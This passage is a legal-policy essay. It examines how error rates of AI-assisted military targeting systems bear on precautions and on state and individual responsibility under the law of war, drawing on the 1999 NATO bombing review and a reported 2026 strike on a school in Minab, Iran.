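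This approach also fits how armies make decisions. An officer who approves the 600th target has read that target's file, but other people approved most of the rest, and she may know nothing about them.

Judging each attack can also protect civilians. An army that has struck 999 lawful targets is not excused if it then strikes a school. If only the overall record mattered, the army could improve its record by bombing more isolated ammunition depots.

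### The case for judging the system as well

Other rules apply beyond a single attack. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats this duty as continuing throughout planning and execution. Article 51(4) covers methods of attack, which may include a classifier that an army uses to list thousands of people.

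An error rate usually depends on decisions made long before any particular strike, such as where to set the classifier's threshold, how long reviewers spend on each file and how often to update a database. Suppose a headquarters cuts review from an hour to 20 seconds, and the share of wrong targets rises from 5% to 10%. Over 1,000 strikes, that means about 100 wrong targets instead of 50. An investigator who looked at the 100 mistakes one at a time could not tell which of them the longer review would have prevented. She would have to examine the policy itself to attribute the increase to the cut.

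In its *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) suggested that repeated attacks in the "grey area" between lawful and unlawful might together breach international law. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor interpreted this narrowly. According to its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, an accumulation of attacks "all of which are deemed to have been lawful" cannot by itself amount to a crime.

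The committee assumed that every attack was lawful, while the judges had in mind attacks whose lawfulness was doubtful. If a lawyer gives each of 20 attacks an independent 80% chance of having been lawful, the chance that all 20 were lawful is only about 1%. That would be a good reason to investigate how the army chose its targets, though it would not be enough to convict anyone for a particular attack.

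The committee itself took a wider view when this favoured NATO. NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed between 10 and 17 people, but broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours. The committee wrote that proportionality should not necessarily focus on one incident, and treated the bombing as part of an integrated attack on Yugoslavia's military communications. This made the advantage look larger than a few hours' interruption to broadcasting. Anyone who counts the advantage from the whole series of attacks should also count the civilian deaths from the whole series.

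### Precautions that work in most cases

The committee's report is the closest thing to an official statement on error rates across a campaign. The committee wrote that anyone assessing an attacker's efforts to tell military from civilian targets should not necessarily look only at one incident. If precautions have worked "in a very high percentage of cases", a small number of failures "does not necessarily mean they are generally inadequate".

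An army could rely on this passage to defend a classifier that is right about nine targets in ten, but the army's critics could rely on it too. If failures in a small share of cases do not show that precautions are generally inadequate, failures in a large share may well do so, even if the army has an excuse for each one. The passage also concerns only the general quality of the precautions, so an army with a good overall record can still be responsible for a particular mistake it should have prevented.

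The committee did not define "a very high percentage" or say what it should be a percentage of. Reportedly, 90% of the names on Lavender's list were correct, and the list left out more than 99.8% of Gaza's civilians. An army that used the second figure could claim a nearly perfect record while attacking thousands of civilians.

The NATO figures are just as ambiguous. Its aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties, and Human Rights Watch documented about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. If each incident involved one sortie, more than 99% of strike sorties caused no recorded civilian deaths. But that percentage doesn't measure how many attacks were careful, since a careful attack can kill civilians and a careless one can hit an empty building. Twelve of the incidents accounted for nearly two thirds of the deaths.

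Some of NATO's weapons missed more often than that 99% might suggest. Fenrick (2001), in *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia*, cites the Canadian government's admission that its pilots missed with 28% of their 361 laser-guided bombs. Missing a target is a different failure from misidentifying one, but both can kill civilians when the attacker has aimed near their homes.

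Fenrick, a lawyer at the tribunal who helped prepare the review, also compares campaigns by civilian deaths per ton of bombs. The figure was 0.08 for NATO in 1999, the same as for the American bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, and 3.5 for Dresden in 1945. These averages are hard to interpret without knowing what each attacker achieved. If NATO's guided bombs destroyed more targets per ton than the bombs dropped in 1972, NATO killed fewer civilians for each target it destroyed, even though the deaths per ton were the same.

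The main criticism of the committee's report is that it cleared NATO largely on NATO's own account. The committee acknowledged that it had relied essentially on public documents, tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest, and not spoken to anyone who directed or carried out the bombing. When the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents, NATO gave a general reply. The committee nevertheless recommended against any investigation, partly because it considered one unlikely to produce enough evidence for charges, even though prosecutors gather such evidence by investigating.

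This criticism also weakens the committee's finding that NATO distinguished military from civilian targets "in the vast majority of cases". The committee had very little usable information about attacks that killed or injured no civilians, and those made up most of the campaign. The committee's statement of principle may still be right, but its report is poor evidence that NATO followed that principle.

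### The Minab school and the 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Nobody has published the actual error rate, but a rate of 1% would mean about ten wrong targets on the first day and 130 over the month.

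One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, at 175 or more. Turse reports that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to a US "targeting error".

The reported cause was an outdated label. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, the owners fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, opened public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly produced coordinates from that entry without checking whether it was current. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an Associated Press assessment that the school was still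 inside the same walled compound as the base, which may explain why nobody questioned the label. But satellite images had shown the conversion years before the war.

Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. US doctrine includes an optional step, called vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone did this.

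No published evidence shows that a classifier chose the school. O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* disputes this, citing its own sources, and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. Just Security says investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted mapping tool had played a part, though officials thought it unlikely. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 article in Outlook India.

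Software could have contributed to the strike without classifying anything. Just Security suggests that if Maven displayed the old label beside new intelligence, it may have made the entry look more reliable than it was. A test of how well Maven recognises vehicles in video would not reveal that problem. A different program might have prevented the strike by comparing old labels with new images and flagging the playground. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied American civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that armies don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

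The Pentagon has released very little. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had played a role, because the investigation was still under way. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still asking for the results in July. The Pentagon had not released them as of 26 November.

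Minab shows that an overall error rate may not settle whether the precautions for a single strike were adequate. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first 1,000, Central Command's precautions would have worked in 99.9% of cases. The US could then cite the NATO committee's passage to defend its system as a whole, but it would still have to explain why nobody looked at a recent image of the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the outdated intelligence that the US failed to take all feasible precautions. This is convincing on the reported facts, because the planners had time before the war and checking a fixed site against a current image takes minutes.

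The work would have been manageable even at a larger scale. If each site took an analyst 15 minutes, 25 analysts could check 1,000 fixed targets in one ten-hour day. The number of targets is therefore a weak excuse for not checking them when an army chooses the opening date and knows most of the addresses in advance.

### Responsibility for errors an army expected

Lawyers use different tests for the responsibility of states and of individuals, so whether it matters that an army knew its error rate depends on whose responsibility is in question.

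| Who is responsible, and for what | What an accuser has to show | What a known error rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| A state, for poor precautions | The army did not do everything feasible to verify its targets | Evidence that it knew more checks were worthwhile |
| A person, for a war crime at the Yugoslavia tribunal | Intention or recklessness | Evidence that she was aware of the risk |
| A person, for a war crime under the International Criminal Court's statute | Intent and knowledge | Usually little about any single strike |
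| A member of the US forces, for dereliction of duty | She neglected a duty that she knew about or should have known about | Evidence that she knew which checks were needed |

A state can breach the law without anyone in its forces committing a crime. Just Security argues that an attack on a civilian object violates the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed, but notes that the US sees no violation if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. On either view, failing to verify a target can be a separate breach.

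NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999 shows the difference between the two kinds of responsibility. The US apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. But the NATO committee opposed a criminal investigation, saying that the aircrew had received the wrong target and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency.

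War crimes require a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A reckless attacker knows there is a serious risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway, without justification. The NATO committee wrote that the required state of mind was "intention or recklessness, not simple negligence". According to Just Security, the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge, and relying on an outdated database entry would probably not meet that test. Neither the US nor Israel is a party to the statute, but many of their allies are.

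Under Article 30 of the statute, a person also intends a consequence if she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor might argue that this covers a commander who approves 1,000 strikes at a 10% error rate, since she is practically certain that some will hit civilians. But the crime of attacking civilians requires an attack intentionally directed at them. The commander knows that about 100 strikes will go wrong but not which ones, and she believes each target is probably lawful. Similarly, a road planner who can forecast next year's deaths does not intend to kill anyone. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger if the error rate were 90%, because the commander would then expect each strike to hit a civilian.

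Where recklessness is enough, how easily an officer could reduce the risk matters as much as the error rate. Suppose she knows that 10% of the entries in a database are out of date and that current photographs would expose most of them. If she has the photographs and does not look, she takes a risk she could easily have avoided. If clouds have hidden the sites for a month and missiles are about to leave one of them, she may be entitled to take the same risk.

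A commander deciding whether to strike the same place again has new information from the first strike. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia just as a passenger train crossed it. It then came round and bombed the other end of the bridge, hitting the train again. The committee's members could not agree on whether the second attack was reckless, though none wanted an investigation. At Minab, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children into a prayer room, which the second then struck. Just Security says investigators must establish whether anyone reassessed the target between the missiles or the crew had programmed all three in advance.

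A UN fact-finding mission judged the Minab strike more harshly than Just Security did. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was indiscriminate and that the US had therefore committed a war crime. It also found grounds to believe that a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd was a war crime. It rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This shows that the US aimed at the building, but not that those who aimed knew it was a school. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

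The reports of ignored warnings could narrow the gap between the two views, because Just Security based its doubts on evidence that nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. Warnings about old entries in general would show awareness of a risk, but if one named the school and reached the officer who approved the strike, she would have known the building was a school.

People in a large organisation often know things they have no authority to act on. Before the embassy bombing, an intelligence officer came to suspect that the target was in the wrong place, but the concern never reached the managers who could have stopped the attack. State responsibility depends little on who in the organisation had the information, but a criminal conviction requires proof of what the individual defendant knew.

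If a measured error rate helps a prosecutor, a cautious officer may prefer not to measure one. The duty to verify reduces the advantage of not knowing, because failing to ask about reliability can itself be a breach. Recklessness can also cover someone who suspects a serious problem and deliberately avoids confirming it.

Just Security suggests that commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded clear information, but that is the statute's test for civilian superiors. A military commander can also be liable if she "should have known". This rule applies only when her forces have committed a crime, so she would not be liable under it if her officers had all made honest mistakes. Dereliction of duty under US military law is a more promising basis for liability, as Just Security says, because it can rest on negligence. But it applies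 only to service members, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update a database.

### When a force has to stop and recalibrate

The treaty's only express duty to stop, in Article 57(2), applies to a single attack on what turns out to be the wrong target. NATO made such an attack on 14 April 1999, when its aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo for well over an hour, killing about 70 civilians. At about 12:40 someone questioned whether Serbian forces travelled in such large convoys, and around 13:00 NATO suspended the attacks until it could verify the target.

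NATO then changed its rules and told pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that NATO recognised its earlier precautions had been insufficient. That may be true, but if every improvement counted as an admission of fault, armies would have a reason not to improve. For the same reason, US courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence.

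No article specifies how many errors oblige an army to stop using a system. The duty depends on what is feasible given what the army has learned. Officers might reasonably trust a database before the first mistake. Once they discover that a ten-year-old entry led to a strike on a school, they know that other old entries may be wrong too, and repeating the same procedure is harder to excuse. The US had an earlier warning in 2000, when the NATO committee found that reviewers of the embassy target had only compared one database with another and so could not detect an error in the underlying data. The US government said at the time that it had taken corrective action, but in the Minab strike, officers reportedly again trusted an entry without checking the building.

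How much the army has to stop depends on the cause of the errors. If they come from old entries for fixed sites, it can suspend strikes on those sites and continue the rest. If a classifier has started to confuse fleeing families with fighters, the army should stop using its scores until it has tested the software on people in the same conditions. A target that someone has verified independently could stay on the list.

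An army can also decide in advance how many errors will make it pause. Suppose it believes that 5% of its targets are wrong, investigates a random sample of 50 each week and pauses if it finds seven or more errors. If the true rate stays at 5%, it will pause unnecessarily about once in 85 weeks. If the rate triples to 15%, it has a 64% chance of pausing in the first week and an 87% chance of pausing within two. The law does not set the threshold at seven, but an army that chooses its threshold beforehand will find it harder to explain away an error count that reaches it.

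Strikes may come too quickly for this kind of learning. Reports of the preliminary Minab finding appeared on 11 March, 11 days after the strike. A campaign that strikes 13,000 targets in a month averages about 430 a day. At that rate, an army that took 11 days to find a fault would strike some 4,700 more targets first. If 2% of them shared the fault, about 95 would be wrong targets. At 50 strikes a week, the same delay would lead to one or two. A force that plans to strike hundreds of targets a day therefore has to do more of its checking beforehand.

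Learning also takes staff, and the US had fewer. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved its civilian protection programme before the war, including work at a new centre meant to reduce civilian harm. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed its review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. A state has to find out whom a targeting system has led it to attack before it can correct the system.
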